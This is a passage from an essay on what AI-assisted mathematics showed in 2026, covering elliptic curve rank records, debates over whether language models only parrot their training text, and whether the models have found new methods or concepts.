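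Search contributed most clearly to a less famous set of results, on elliptic curves. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent rational solutions needed to generate all the others, except for at most a finite number. The record rank was at least 28 in 2006 and at least 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had since raised it to 30, 31 and then 32 within about three months. One participant, the amateur number theorist Samuel Li, estimates that he and others have searched around 10¹⁹ curves, which have yielded three of rank at least 32.

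All the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Li has since found several other surfaces that work as well, so the search extended the technique rather than just running it for longer. But nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and the mathematicians Quanta Magazine interviewed see no sign that any person or machine has the new idea needed to find out. One of them, Lewis Combes, had half-expected a new record every week, which would have hinted at an unpublished method, but the records stopped at 32.

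### Parrots and Babylonians

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to the news about the Riemann hypothesis with a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title was meant to mock the parrot slogan, but so many readers took it as an insult to the models that he had to add a note explaining that he was being ironic. His implied argument is that a system that could only repeat its training text could not have proved the hypothesis.

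The argument is strong against the claims about copying and generalisation. No document contained the proof, and if lightly adapting a similar proof had been enough, number theorists would have done it already. The argument doesn't address Bender's claim that a model's words express no intent, since a proof is valid whatever its writer intended. It also leaves out the contributions of Alpöge and a proof checker, who shared the work with the model.

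In *All the math we will not see*, the mathematician Alessandro Della Corte (2026) doubts that language models could make discoveries more distant from the mathematics they were trained on. He imagines that the Babylonians of 600 BC had today's AI technology and trained a model on the mathematics of their time. He doubts that it would have come up with Archimedes' results on floating bodies, or that a model trained in London in 1550 would have invented forcing, a twentieth-century technique for showing that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. In his view, mathematics grows out of practical needs, physical experience and changing tastes as well as earlier mathematics. Language models have read far more mathematics than any person, but they have almost none of these other sources to draw on.

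Nobody has run this experiment, so its result is only what most of us would expect. The comparison is also uneven, because no single Londoner in 1550 could have invented forcing either. That took thousands of mathematicians four centuries, and the fair equivalent would be a large community of models that could publish, criticise and build on one another's work for a very long time. A modern model limited to surviving Babylonian mathematics could also fail simply because there is far too little text to train it on.

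Della Corte's more careful claim survives these objections. He accepts that AI may produce results of the highest technical difficulty, and even new paradigms one day, but argues that they would differ from the mathematics that people would have created. The 2026 proofs can't refute that, because they settled questions that people had already posed, in terms already defined by people. A more practical test would be to train a model only on text from before, say, 1900 and look for concepts that mathematicians introduced later or never introduced.

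### Known methods, new methods and new concepts

There is now strong evidence that models can recombine known methods. The unit distance proof is the best-documented case, because experts have traced nearly every part of it to earlier work. Another case came in September, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a result on equations for fluid flow. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

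Finding a new method goes further than applying a known one, though the boundary is blurred. Letting the number of coordinates grow was new to the unit distance problem but familiar in other parts of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a better example. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a related theorem. Stepanov's proof relies on how many times over a function is zero at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting, and Claude then proposed imitating the missing equivalent with a very long chain of standard operations, about √X of them for a sum of length X. He says this was one of tens of such moments, and expects it to astonish other mathematicians.

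If that account is right, a model supplied an essential part of a new method. But the account is one participant's description of an argument that hardly anyone has fully understood, and some of the founding ideas may have been his. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, and it will not be possible to say how much of it was new until they do. Gowers proposed a demanding standard in August, saying he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a technique unlike anything he had considered and quickly led to much further work.

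There is hardly any evidence yet that language models can develop new concepts. Physics World points out that Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and that posing good problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, notes in the *Remarks* that the unit distance proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Idrissi, who uses language models heavily in his research, hasn't seen much sign that they can build a theory over time or decide which results a paper should be organised around.

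This could reflect a limit of the models or just what people have asked them to do. Companies test models on lists of open problems because solutions are easy to recognise and attract press coverage. No test shows whether a definition is fruitful, and mathematicians may take decades to find out.
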